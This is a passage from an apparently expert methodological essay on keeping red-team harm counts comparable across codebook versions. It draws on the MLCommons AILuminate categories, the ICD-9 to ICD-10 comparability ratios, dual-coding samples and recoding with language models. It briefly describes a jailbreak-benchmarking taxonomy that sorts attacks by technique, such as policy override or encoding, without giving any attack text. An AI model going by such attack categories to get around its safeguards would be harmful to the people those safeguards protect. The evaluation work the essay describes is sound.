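The three narrower matches assume that the team's drug, threat and fraud cases all involve crimes. If so, at least 110 + 45 + 120 = 275 attempts belong under nonviolent crimes. Attempts under the other three codes could belong there too, so the maximum is 500, the team's total. For indiscriminate weapons, the team can only say that the count is between 0 and 80.

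The total can also change between organizations. When the team revised its own codebook, all 500 successful attempts still counted as successful. But AILuminate allows replies that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so some of the 105 harassment cases might not count as failures under its standard.

The match between the team's codes and the AILuminate categories is many-to-many, because one code corresponds to several categories and one category to several codes. As with a split code, the team needs weights to convert the counts. It can estimate them by coding a sample of its own transcripts under both lists, but it can't use another organization's weights.

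Suppose 20 of the team's 80 weapons attempts concern chemical weapons and 60 concern illegal guns. A quarter of the attempts under its weapons code then belong under indiscriminate weapons. A second organization has 80 weapons attempts and defines the code in the same words, but it hired chemists as testers, and 70 of its attempts concern chemical weapons. Applying the first team's weight would give the second organization 20 attempts under indiscriminate weapons instead of 70. The two organizations can use the same correspondence table, but each needs its own weights, because the weights depend on what its testers tried.

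Linking two organizations' codes through a third list can also mislead, because two codes that fall inside the same category of that list may have no case in common. For example, one organization's drugs code and another's fraud code may both fall inside nonviolent crimes.

### How MLCommons revised its list

A shared taxonomy, a list of categories that many organizations adopt, would remove the need for most of these tables. Ten organizations would need 45 tables to compare counts in every pair, but only ten if each mapped its codes to the shared list. But the shared list will change, as the MLCommons safety benchmark did between version 0.5 in 2024 and version 1.0.

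Version 0.5 had 13 categories, and AILuminate has 12 because MLCommons merged elections into specialized advice, which also covers financial, health and legal advice. All seven categories that had tests in version 0.5 kept their names, but not all of them have the same contents in Mattson's definitions as in those of Ghosh and colleagues.

| Content | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
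| Elections | Separate category, untested | Part of specialized advice | Merged |
| Non-sexual child abuse | Listed under non-violent crimes | Listed under violent crimes | Moved |
| Violence against people for traits such as race | Listed under hate | Hate-motivated violence listed under violent crimes | Moved |
| Dangerous challenges and hoaxes | Listed under suicide and self-harm | Not listed there; claims that dangerous activities are safe come under specialized advice | Probably moved |
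| Violence toward animals | Not listed | Listed under violent crimes | Added |
| Hacking | Not listed | Listed under nonviolent crimes | Added |
| Prostitution, indecent exposure | Listed under sex-related crimes | Not listed | Dropped from the list |

Both versions give examples, not complete lists, so an unlisted item might still count. Mattson's text was somewhat inconsistent about child abuse. The main list puts non-sexual abuse under non-violent crimes, but a note on overlapping categories puts physical abuse under violent crimes and child labor under non-violent crimes. Version 1.0 may therefore have clarified where child abuse belongs more than it changed the categories. The change to self-harm was deliberate, since Mattson announced that version 1.0 would label unintentional harm as specialized advice.

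Of the seven tested categories, only child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons look nearly unchanged between versions 0.5 and 1.0, though their prompts differ. MLCommons built the 43,090 test items of version 0.5 from templates, whereas three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts for version 1.0.

The elections merge also changed what counts as a failure. Mattson gave election misinformation as an example of the serious risks that justified including a category. Under AILuminate's specialized advice rule, annotators check whether a reply gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A reply that gives the wrong polling day and recommends checking the date would apparently pass.

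MLCommons retires old results. Under the rules in Mattson, anyone who publishes a result must give the version number of the test and declare that results from a deprecated version are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". Researchers may still publish new results from an old version if they also report results from the newest one. According to Mattson, version 0.5 was never meant for judging real systems. These rules prevent invalid comparisons, but comparing old and new systems properly would still require running both on the same version.

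Grades are no substitute for comparable counts, because MLCommons assigns them relative to a reference that can change. Ghosh and colleagues set the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A system is graded "good" if it has 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "poor" if it has at least 3 times as many. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. If it improved from 4 percent to 1 percent, a system that breaks the rules on 4 percent of prompts would drop from good to poor.

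### What AILuminate's category figures measure

AILuminate's figures also differ from red-team harm counts because MLCommons assigned each category 1,000 prompts in the official test. The number of prompts in a category therefore does not reflect how often people ask for that harm or how easily testers find it. Thirty violations in the hate category mean that 3 percent of the replies to the hate prompts broke a rule, whereas a red team's 30 hate cases have no comparable denominator.

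Equal quotas also make the overall score depend on how MLCommons divides the categories. Suppose a system fails on 10 percent of election prompts and 1 percent of all others. If elections had kept its own category and 1,000 prompts, the overall violation rate would be (12 × 1 + 10) / 13, or 1.7 percent. In AILuminate, elections shares 1,000 prompts with three other kinds of advice. If each gets 250, the specialized advice category has a rate of 3.25 percent and the overall rate is (11 × 1 + 3.25) / 12, or 1.2 percent. The merge would lower the same system's overall violation rate by about 30 percent.

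The second difference is that AILuminate categorizes prompts rather than replies. Human annotators, whose labels MLCommons used to train and check its automated judge, decide whether a reply breaks any category's rule, but they don't have to say which one. The benchmark then counts each violation under the prompt's category, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. In their example, a defamation prompt could draw a reply that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime, and this would be recorded as a defamation failure.

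Suppose 30 of the 1,000 defamation prompts draw violating replies, of which only 18 are defamatory, and 9 prompts in other categories also draw defamatory replies. AILuminate would report 30 violations for defamation, and a red team that coded the replies by content would report 27. The totals are close, but only 18 cases are in both. Ghosh and colleagues may assign violations by the content of the reply in a future version. That would bring the categories closer to red-team codes, but the counts would no longer be comparable with those from earlier versions.

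### Rules for reproducible labels

In February 2026, MLCommons introduced what it calls a taxonomy-first method for testing jailbreaks, and stressed that this was not a new benchmark (MLCommons, 2026). The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), is separate from the later report on version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark. The method's taxonomy sorts attacks by how a prompt manipulates the model, for example by trying to override its policies or by encoding the request. The harm categories remain a second, independent set of labels.

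The February paper argues that when categories overlap or mix levels of detail, annotators agree less and comparisons between organizations become unstable. Organizations can also build quite different sets of attacks under the same informal labels. The paper recommends assigning each prompt to exactly one lowest-level category, or leaf, splitting categories by the same kind of rule within each level, and writing definitions concrete enough to produce test prompts from. Maple and colleagues drafted the list of categories top down, refined it against examples bottom up, and alternated between the two until it was stable. The refining step is close to constant comparison, a method from qualitative research.

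A rule of one leaf per prompt is single coding. Two people may still pick different leaves, and only a test of agreement can show whether they do. The method also covers only single prompts, so it excludes much human red teaming, where the attack unfolds over a conversation.

The rule suits harms less well than attack techniques. Mattson's team did something similar in version 0.5, writing each test prompt to fit only one hazard category to avoid double counting. Some prompts, such as violent hate speech, still fitted two. Avoiding overlap can also leave some of the most serious cases out of a test. The team wrote no prompts about terrorists seeking chemical or nuclear weapons, although it noted that many real cases involve terrorism. It was considering letting one item have several tags in later versions.

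### The case for and against a common list

Ghosh and colleagues want AILuminate's categories to give companies, academics and regulators a common language for minimum safety requirements. The practical case for one is strong. Mattson's team had to write new prompts partly because existing datasets used very similar categories but defined them in importantly different ways. Version 0.5 was also compared with 17 other taxonomies, and the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* reports that they cover largely the same hazards but divide them differently. If that is right, many organizations could adopt a common list without giving up much of what they care about.

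A common list records a harm only if its writers thought of it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English and to US cultural norms, without a public comment period. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes one attempt to correct for this. The main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts, so MLCommons hired Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization, to write 1,000 prompts each on hate and sex-related crimes with help from social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. Tattle's prompts kept the shared category names but could include abuse that the main suppliers would not have recognized. Local knowledge can therefore improve the tests within a category, but it can't help with a harm that has no category.

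A hospital testing a chatbot may fear a wrong dose most, but AILuminate doesn't measure the accuracy of medical advice, and a wrong dose with a disclaimer would pass. The hospital could report an excellent score for specialized advice while its patients were in danger. Even an existing category can be too coarse for specialists. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to look for unacceptable replies that ordinary annotators might miss. The group proposed judging replies according to how suicidal the user appears to be, which the single category doesn't take into account.

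The objections are good reasons not to use a common list as the only codebook, but an organization can still use one alongside its own codes by placing each code inside a single shared category. Each code is then either narrower than its category or equivalent to it, so the organization can add up its counts and report them under the shared headings. Harms with no shared category, such as a wrong dose, need a separate line next to the shared total so that the report doesn't omit them.

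The larger hypothetical team would have to change its codebook to do this, adding separate codes for illegal guns and chemical weapons and splitting harassment by whether the insult concerned a sensitive characteristic such as race. Those distinctions might be useless to its engineers. The team would also have to check its placements whenever MLCommons revised the list. A team that had filed false polling dates under elections in 2024 would have found that version 1.0 had dropped the category, and would have had to decide whether a false date with a disclaimer was still a failure.

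## Recoding old data and measuring the break between versions

A team that revises its codebook, or adopts a shared list, has four ways to handle the counts it has already published. From the most expensive to the cheapest, it can recode all the old attempts, dual-code a random sample of them, combine codes until the old and new headings cover the same cases, or declare a break in the series. The larger invented team wants something from round 1 to compare with its 110 harassment cases in round 2, and its options look like this:

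| Option | Round 1 transcripts to reread | Round 1 figure | Round 2 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recode everything | 500 | 105 | 110 |
| Dual-code 40 attempts from each old code | 160 | About 105, probably between 84 and 126 | 110 |
| Combine harassment and threats | 0 | 150 | 170 |
| Declare a break | 0 | None | 110 |

At five minutes per transcript, recoding everything takes about 42 hours, and recoding only the sample takes about 13. For large exercises, sampling is the only practical option. At the same pace, one person working full time would need about two and a half years to recode the 62,000 successful attempts from the Gray Swan contest.

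Only a full recode gives an actual figure for every new code, but part of the data is sometimes enough for a single code. The larger team could get its exact harassment figure from the 150 attempts that version 1 put under harassment, because the new harassment code takes no attempts from any other old code. For fraud, it would have to read the other 350. If version 2 also counts some replies as harmful that version 1 did not, the team has to read its 1,500 failed attempts as well.

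Combining codes takes no extra work, but the combined count measures something broader. A team that declares a break leaves a gap in the chart, prints the version number on each side and makes no claim about change across the gap. That is the right choice if nobody kept the transcripts, or if a category is so small that a sample would reveal almost nothing.

### Estimating a transition table

Dual coding a sample works because the team already knows the old counts and needs only the share of each old code that belongs to each new code. The team draws a random sample from each old code, and a coder applies both versions of the codebook to every sampled record. For each old code, the team then calculates the share of sampled records that went to each new code. These shares make up the transition table and are the weights in the conversion formula for split codes. To estimate the count for a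 new code, the team multiplies each old count by the share that went to that new code and adds the results.

Suppose the larger team samples 40 attempts from each version 1 code:

| Version 1 code | Round 1 count | Weapons | Drugs | Harassment | Threats | Fraud | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 200 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Harassment | 150 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
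| Deception | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

The estimate for fraud is

200 × 2/40 + 100 × 36/40 + 50 × 16/40 = 10 + 90 + 20 = 120

which matches the full recode, because the sample in this example has exactly the right proportions. A real sample would be off by some amount.

The comparability ratio is the new count of a category divided by its old count on the same records. For harassment it is 105/150, or 0.70, and for fraud, the successor to deception, it is 120/100, or 1.20. The team has to scale the sample up to the old counts before dividing. Dividing the 54 sampled records coded as fraud by the 40 coded as deception would give 1.35, because a sampled record from dangerous instructions stands for five attempts and one from "other" for only 1.25.

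The sample size also limits how precise the ratio can be. When 28 of 40 harassment records keep their code, the standard error of the share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 0.07, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. Applied to 150 records, that gives a range of 84 to 126. Round 2's count of 110 falls well inside this range, so the published fall from 150 to 110 is no longer evident, but the sample is too small to show whether harassment rose or fell slightly.

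The interval is a little too wide because the team read more than a quarter of the 150 records, and correcting for that narrows it to 87 to 123. Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points would take reading about 103 of the 150. With categories this small, the team might as well read them all. Sampling saves much more work when a code has thousands of records, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly grows with the number of records.

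The estimate for fraud is less certain, at roughly 102 to 138. More than half of that uncertainty comes from two scam instructions in the sample of attempts coded as dangerous instructions, which represent 10 attempts. The sample had about a one in ten chance of containing no scam instructions, in which case the team would have put fraud at 110 and concluded that the dangerous instructions code had simply split in two. When a small share of a large code moves to a smaller one, a sample can easily miss the change, even though it can greatly alter the smaller code's count.

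The coder should apply version 1 again instead of copying the old label. Otherwise the ratio also reflects any drift in the coders' habits since round 1.

### How the United States measured the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10

The best-known dual-coding study concerns causes of death. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and switched to ICD-10 in 1999. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories instead of about 5,000, and new rules for choosing among several conditions on one death certificate. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001), a report from the National Center for Health Statistics at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), measured how the switch changed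 the counts.

A doctor filling in a death certificate lists a chain of conditions, such as a stroke that led to pneumonia. Mortality statistics count each death under one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. With single coding like this, the rule for choosing the underlying cause matters as much as the list of cause categories.

The center already had ICD-9 codes for everyone who died in 1996. Anderson and colleagues ran the stored text of those death certificates through ICD-10 versions of the center's software. One program coded every condition on a certificate, and another applied the selection rules to pick the underlying cause. By the time of the report, they had both codes for 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths, or 80 percent. For each cause, they divided the ICD-10 count by the ICD-9 count.

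| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia (blood infection) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | Now chosen over pneumonia; now includes septic shock |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.8343 | HIV now chosen when the certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | Other conditions now chosen over pneumonia |
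| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | Now includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 | Moves in and out cancel |

The pneumonia count changed because of a rule for selecting the cause of death, not because the disease was redefined. Under both revisions, if the selected condition is a direct consequence of another one on the certificate, the coder picks the other one instead. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so deaths moved from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease, septicemia and several other causes. A red team's harm counts would also shift if it changed its rule for picking the main code when a reply shows two harms, even if every definition stayed the same.

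Deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998, under ICD-9, to 63,686 in 1999, according to preliminary ICD-10 data, an apparent drop of 30.7 percent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the study's ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144 deaths, so the drop on a comparable basis was only 0.7 percent. The revision also changed the ranking of causes. When Anderson and colleagues ranked the 1996 deaths under each revision, Alzheimer's disease moved from outside the top ten under ICD-9 to eighth under ICD-10, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

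The ratios measure the new rules as the software applied them, including the software's mistakes. Part of the fall in deaths coded to viral hepatitis came from an error in the software's tables that sent some deaths to a category for the disease's after-effects. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents started at 0.8527 because ICD-10 coders could no longer assume that an accident on a road involved a motor vehicle. The United States then decided to keep that assumption, and the ratio became 0.9754. Anderson and colleagues warned that the new ratio applied only to data coded after that decision, and that some states' releases might not reflect it. A red team that changes its coding instructions after measuring a ratio has to measure the ratio again.

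### Equal flows, mismatched headings and missing records

A category's ratio can be 1.00 even if records moved in and out of it, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Their standard errors make it possible to tell whether any did. Anencephaly, a fatal birth defect, accounted for 299 infant deaths under both revisions, and the ratio's standard error is zero, as expected if no record moved. Kidney cancer also has identical counts, 9,521 under each revision, but its standard error is 0.0022. When the ratio is 1, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of records that moved, divided by the count. This implies that about (0.0022 × 9,521)², or 440, kidney cancer records moved, some 220 in each direction.

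For the larger team, "other" lost 20 attempts and gained 10, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If it had gained 20, the ratio would have been 1.00 even though two-fifths of the category had changed, and someone reading the "other" transcripts for new kinds of failure would find a different mixture. The gains and losses could also stop balancing in the next round, if testers find more of one kind of attempt than the other. The transition table shows both the losses and the gains, so a team should publish it alongside the ratios.

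A ratio can also be misleading if the two counts come from different lists of headings. The United States published ICD-9 deaths under 72 main headings and ICD-10 deaths under 113. The old list combined accidents and adverse effects under one heading, whereas the new one counted adverse effects of medical treatment separately. The National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction* lists 3,228 such deaths from complications of medical care and 276 from adverse effects of drugs in 1998. Dividing the new count of accidents by the old one would have made the loss of these deaths look like a change in how coders classified accidents, when it came only from how the tables grouped them.

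Anderson and colleagues avoided this by assigning ICD-9 codes to each of the 113 new headings before calculating any ratios. They could because ICD-9 had thousands of detailed codes to regroup. The larger team's version 1 has only four codes, so the team has to regroup the new codes instead. Dividing the 80 weapons attempts by the 200 dangerous-instructions attempts gives 0.40, mostly because the report now counts weapons and drugs separately. Combining them gives the true ratio, 190/200, or 0.95.

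Some causes of death were more likely than others to be among the missing fifth of the records. The software rejected more than 450,000 certificates because it did not recognize the wording or because they mentioned causes that need careful reading, such as maternal deaths, surgical complications and adverse drug effects. Staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the report came out. The study also left out about 40,000 certificates, mostly for suicides, homicides and other deaths from injury, whose stored text still listed the cause as pending or gave the wrong cause. Anderson and colleagues assumed that, for most causes, the excluded records would have moved between categories much as the included ones did. They published no ratio for a cause if the file held less than half of its deaths or, with two exceptions, if either count was below 20.

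Later figures suggest that the assumption was reasonable for common causes. CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a reference page updated in September 2026, gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease, compared with preliminary ratios of 0.6982 and 1.5536. The missing records mattered most for the causes in which they were concentrated, such as pregnancy and childbirth. The preliminary study could not publish a ratio for that cause, and the page now gives 1.1404.

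Red teams should be more worried than the statisticians were, because the attempts coders find hard are often near a boundary, and a revision moves boundaries. Suppose the larger team sets aside 30 of its 150 harassment attempts as too ambiguous to code quickly, and 24 of them turn out to be politely worded threats. Of the other 120, 99 keep the harassment code. The ratio from those 120 is 0.825, which predicts 124 harassment cases in the full sample, but coding all 150 would give 105. A team that can't finish its sample should draw a smaller random sample and code all of it.

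### When a ratio does not carry over

A comparability ratio reflects the mix of old-code cases in the data used to calculate it. Anderson and colleagues found that this mix was already changing for Alzheimer's disease. Nearly all the deaths that ICD-10 added to the category came from one ICD-9 code, presenile dementia. In 1996, ICD-9 coders recorded 21,397 deaths from Alzheimer's disease and 11,877 from presenile dementia. By 1998 the figures were 22,725 and 15,672. Adding the two codes together approximates the ICD-10 count, so the ratio on 1998 data would be about (22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725, or 1.69. Using the 1996 ratio would have put the 1998 total too low by about 3,100 deaths, and readers would have mistaken those deaths for an increase in 1999.

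Subgroups can differ even more. CDC warns that the ratios may not be appropriate for particular ages, races or sexes, because the groups differ in what they die of. Anderson and colleagues left open whether the differences were large enough to need separate ratios, but their own results show a large difference for infants. The ratio for strokes and related diseases is 1.0588 for all ages but 0.4724 for infants, because ICD-10 moved a kind of brain damage from lack of oxygen out of that category and into birth injuries. Applying the all-ages ratio to the 163 infant deaths in this category under ICD-9 would predict 173 under ICD-10, but the actual number was 77.

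A red team does the same thing if it measures a ratio on one model and applies it to another. Suppose the larger team also tested a second model under version 1 and counted 150 harassment cases, of which 120 were threats. The ratio of 0.70 predicts 105 cases under version 2, but recoding would leave only the 30 that were not threats. The two models have identical version 1 counts, so the team could not detect the error from those counts. A transition table from the first model would fail in the same way, as one organization's weights do when applied to another. Dual coding 40 of the second model's harassment records would reveal the problem, since only about 8 would keep the code.

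Even for a single model, the ratio may not convert version 2 counts back to version 1 accurately. To continue the version 1 series, the team might divide round 2's 110 harassment cases by 0.70, which gives 157. Coders applying version 1 to round 2 would have found 170, because testers elicited more threats that round. Anyone using a ratio for another model, language or group of testers therefore needs a small dual-coded sample from each. If that is too expensive, the remaining options are to combine codes or declare a break.

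### Recoding with language models

Language models have made a full recode much cheaper, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people apply the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that divided the people, and rewriting a vague codebook raised agreement for everyone. But the tasks were yes-or-no questions, and the three people were the researchers themselves, who deliberately did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team that talks through its disagreements might agree more closely.

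Longer lists of codes are harder to apply. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a model used a frozen codebook to sort software engineering papers into 22 categories. Its agreement with each of two human coders (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.64 and 0.80, compared with 0.62 between the two people. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got worse results on transcripts of tutoring sessions in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. A panel of models using a codebook that two experts had refined over six months matched the experts' labels 57.8 percent of the time. The best alternative, in which a model rewrote an early draft of the codebook using experts' labels and reasons for disputed cases, reached 64.9 percent.

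The material closest to red teaming is in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them. Six models coded 198 conversations and agreed with the author's labels at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. The author and two students coded fifty other conversations and reached only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The students had spent about 45 minutes going over the codebook with the author. The models may have followed the written rules more closely than the briefly trained students did, but the kappa figures measure agreement only with the person who wrote the codebook.

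A red team should use the same model with the same instructions to code both rounds, because a change of coder can look like a change in harm.

A red team that adds a code may want to know how often the harm occurred in earlier rounds. The closest parallel is a study of violent deaths. The National Violent Death Reporting System, a CDC database, holds records of more than 270,000 suicides from 2003 to 2019. Staff read investigators' reports and fill in more than 600 variables from a codebook. Adding a variable would normally mean going back over every case. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model to do this.

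In the first test, on 50 existing yes-or-no variables, the best model, Llama-3-70B, matched the staff's labels 85 percent of the time on a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, and 82 percent on a random sample. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if a circumstance appears in only one case in ten, a program that always answered no would be right 90 percent of the time. The model did very well on concrete facts, such as whether someone had been playing with a gun, but agreed with staff in only about two-thirds of cases on whether the person had a mental health problem. For six of the harder variables, an expert reviewed records without seeing either label. Where the model and the staff disagreed, the expert found that the staff's label did not fit the report 38 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent where they agreed. Some apparent model errors were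 therefore old human errors. Recoding would correct them, but the corrections would show up in a comparability ratio as an effect of the new codebook.

The new variable recorded whether the person had been in contact with a legal professional, directly or by implication. An expert corrected the model's labels in batches, and the model rewrote the codebook after each batch. This took 3.5 hours of the expert's time and 125 narratives, whereas writing a codebook by hand took three people about four weeks and 350 narratives. Ranjit and colleagues tested both codebooks on 634 narratives that experts had labeled. They used macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages the classes. Llama-3-70B scored 0.80 with the new codebook, 0.78 with the handmade one and 0.57 with only the variable's name and possible answers.

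They then ran the model on a larger set of 756,645 narratives about 483,303 deaths, and it found evidence of legal contact in 12.7 percent of the narratives. A caption in the same paper gives 10.4 percent of 270,000 narratives, apparently from an earlier run. The difference may come from the added records, but the paper doesn't explain it. Neither figure is adjusted for the model's errors. The rate for direct contact is only 0.53 percent of narratives, so a few false positives per thousand would change it greatly.

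Errors of this size matter for measuring a break. The larger invented team's revision moved 85 of its 500 attempts to a code that was not a direct successor of the old one. A model that mislabels 15 percent of attempts makes 75 errors, nearly as many as the moves being measured. Running the model under both versions of the codebook helps, because mistakes it makes both times cancel out of the ratio.

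The team can also have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the model's total. Suppose the model assigns 125 of the 500 attempts to harassment. In a random sample of 100, it gives that code to 25, and people give it to 21. The model overcounts by 4 in every 100, or 20 in 500, so the corrected estimate is 105. If those four were its only errors on harassment in the sample, the 95 percent interval is about 86 to 124. With only the people's labels for the 100 attempts, the interval would be about 65 to 145.

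Nakamura and colleagues object that corrections like this assume each text has one right label. They propose reporting a range that allows for ambiguous texts, using disagreement between models to estimate how many there are. A red team could use a simpler version. If every model assigns 95 attempts to harassment and only some models assign another 30, the team can report a count between 95 and 125. The range accounts for borderline cases but misses any error that all the models share, so a person still has to read some of the transcripts on which the models agree.

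Disagreement among models is also a good guide to which transcripts experts should read before finalizing a codebook. He and colleagues score it from 0, when all the models choose the same label, to 1, when every model chooses a different one. Six models split evenly between two labels score 0.39. But a team should estimate its transition table from a separate random sample, because the high-scoring transcripts cluster around the boundaries between codes. A sample of them would contain too many attempts that change code, and harassment's ratio would come out well below 0.70.

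### Keeping the transcripts and protecting the coders

Of these methods, only combining codes works without the original text. US statisticians could recode the 1996 deaths because the wording of the certificates was still on file. In the nearly complete version of the recoded file, which Miniño and Anderson describe in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, 21,290 of the 2,318,212 records (0.9 percent) have no ICD-10 codes. For some of these, the original input files had been lost. For others, a state had corrected the cause of death and the center had updated the coded record but not the text, so the new software would have coded the wrong cause.

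A red team can make the same mistake if a coder corrects a label after talking to the tester and doesn't add the explanation to the transcript. The file should hold the full record of every attempt, any images and all later corrections. If a privacy rule requires the team to delete transcripts after a fixed time, the team should finish dual coding before then, because no one can measure the break between codebook versions afterwards.

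Stored transcripts are a hazard. The larger team's weapons transcripts may contain usable instructions, and records of privacy violations contain the personal details the system disclosed. Ranjit and colleagues ran all their models on their own machines so that no death records went to an outside company. Red teams with sensitive transcripts can do the same, but only with models whose weights are available. A model that refuses to process violent or sexual text would also leave the worst attempts out of the recode, much as the mortality software set aside difficult certificates.

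Recoding also means that people read the material again. Ranjit and colleagues report that labeling the 634 test narratives took three months and was emotionally demanding. Their supervising expert held check-ins every two weeks, offered individual meetings, and told the annotators to take a break and do something they enjoyed whenever they felt the slightest wish to stop. Ranjit and colleagues don't report whether these steps worked, and the group had only one expert and two trained students.

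Reading 160 transcripts instead of 500 cuts coders' exposure to harmful material by about two-thirds, which is a reason to sample even if the team could recode everything. A model can reduce exposure further by coding all the transcripts first, so that people read only the random check and the disputed cases. But coders who are allowed to stop at any time will tend to stop at the worst transcripts. The team should pass each skipped transcript to another coder, or record it as missing under its old code, so that the skips don't bias the ratio.

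## Versioning and documenting a codebook

Dual coding requires the old transcripts and someone who can apply version 1 of the codebook as the first coders did, possibly a year after the team replaced it. That person may never have met the first coders and may be new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and more than half had under a year's experience. The team therefore has to write down much of what an experienced coder knows about a code.

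### What an entry contains

MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (1998), in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*, recommend six parts for each codebook entry: a label, a short definition, a full definition, guidance on when to use the code, guidance on when not to use it, and examples. The short definition is a reminder for a coder in the middle of a batch, and the full one covers cases the reminder doesn't settle. The guidance on when not to use a code should name the code to use instead, because a coder who rejects one code still has to pick another.

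The small invented team widened its harassment code after finding a polite note that hinted at damage to a neighbor's car. Its entry might look like this before and after the revision:

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | C01 | C05 |
| Label | Harassment | Harassment |
| Short definition | Insults or demeans someone | Insults, demeans or threatens someone |
| Full definition | Language that insults or demeans a person or group | Language that insults or demeans a person or group, or that warns them of harm to themselves, their family or their property, openly or by implication |
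| Use when | The system writes an insult or sharpens one that the tester supplied | As in version 1, and when the target would reasonably read the text as a threat |
| Do not use when | The reply explains how to hurt someone (use dangerous instructions) | The reply explains how to hurt someone (use dangerous information); the system threatens someone while posing as another person or organization (use impersonation) |
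| Examples | A message calling a named coworker worthless | The coworker message; the note about the neighbor's car |
| Near miss | None | A note saying that the writer will ask the city to tow the car |

The new rule about impersonation applies only to threats, which version 1 didn't cover, so all 20 harassment attempts from the first round still qualify. The entry also referred to the code for dangerous instructions, which the team had renamed, so the editor had to update the reference. Otherwise, coders would have looked for a code that no longer existed.

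The near miss is an addition to the 1998 format. Both notes are polite letters to a neighbor about his parking, and a new coder can learn where the boundary lies more quickly by comparing them than by reading the phrase "harm to their property". For some codes, such as weapons, the best examples are too dangerous to print. The entry can instead give the numbers of the stored attempts, so that coders with access can look them up, and the published codebook can describe the attempts in general terms.

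### Identifiers and retired codes

Each code needs an identifier that the team never reuses, even after retiring the code. If the small team retired C03 (privacy violation) and later gave that identifier to a code for copyright, a program that matches codes by identifier would add their counts together.

The safest rule is to give a revised code a new identifier whenever the revision could lead a coder to place a case differently. Under that rule, all six codes in version 2 get new identifiers. The "dangerous information" code needs one even though its definition hasn't changed, because its name has, and the coder had been going by the old name. The residual code needs one because it is still defined as "anything the other codes don't cover", and the other codes now cover different things.

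Renumbering everything is a nuisance, and people will keep using the labels in conversation. The US nonprofit MITRE instead versions each entry in ATT&CK, its catalog of the methods that attackers use against computer systems. An entry's version number rises from 1.0 to 1.1 for a minor change or to 2.0 for a major one. This works for counting if everyone who reports a count gives both the entry's identifier and its version.

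ATT&CK also shows what happens when an identifier changes meaning. The catalog groups attackers' techniques under tactics, the goals the techniques serve. TA0005 used to be Defense Evasion, which MITRE's *ATT&CK Mapping* describes as trying to avoid detection. Version 19, released in April 2026, split that tactic in two. According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a customer guide from the security company Elastic, Stealth took over TA0005, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or breaking defenses, got the new identifier TA0112. Reusing TA0005 is defensible because Stealth is close to the old description, so old references still point to a similar tactic. But a company that counts alerts by tactic would see its TA0005 count fall after remapping its alerts, even if attackers behaved exactly as before.

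MITRE is more careful about techniques that it retires. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls an entry revoked if another entry has replaced it, and deprecated if it is out of use with no replacement. In version 19, MITRE revoked nine techniques for attacking industrial control systems and named the successor of each. Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, for example, both became sub-techniques of Insecure Credentials. MITRE's *Relationship Types* explains that in the data files, a "revoked-by" link that a program can follow points from the old entry to the new one.

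If a red team replaces a code, later cases of that harm are counted under the new code. If the team drops a code without replacing it, later cases will probably be counted under "other", and a reader who sees the code's counts end could think the harm had stopped.

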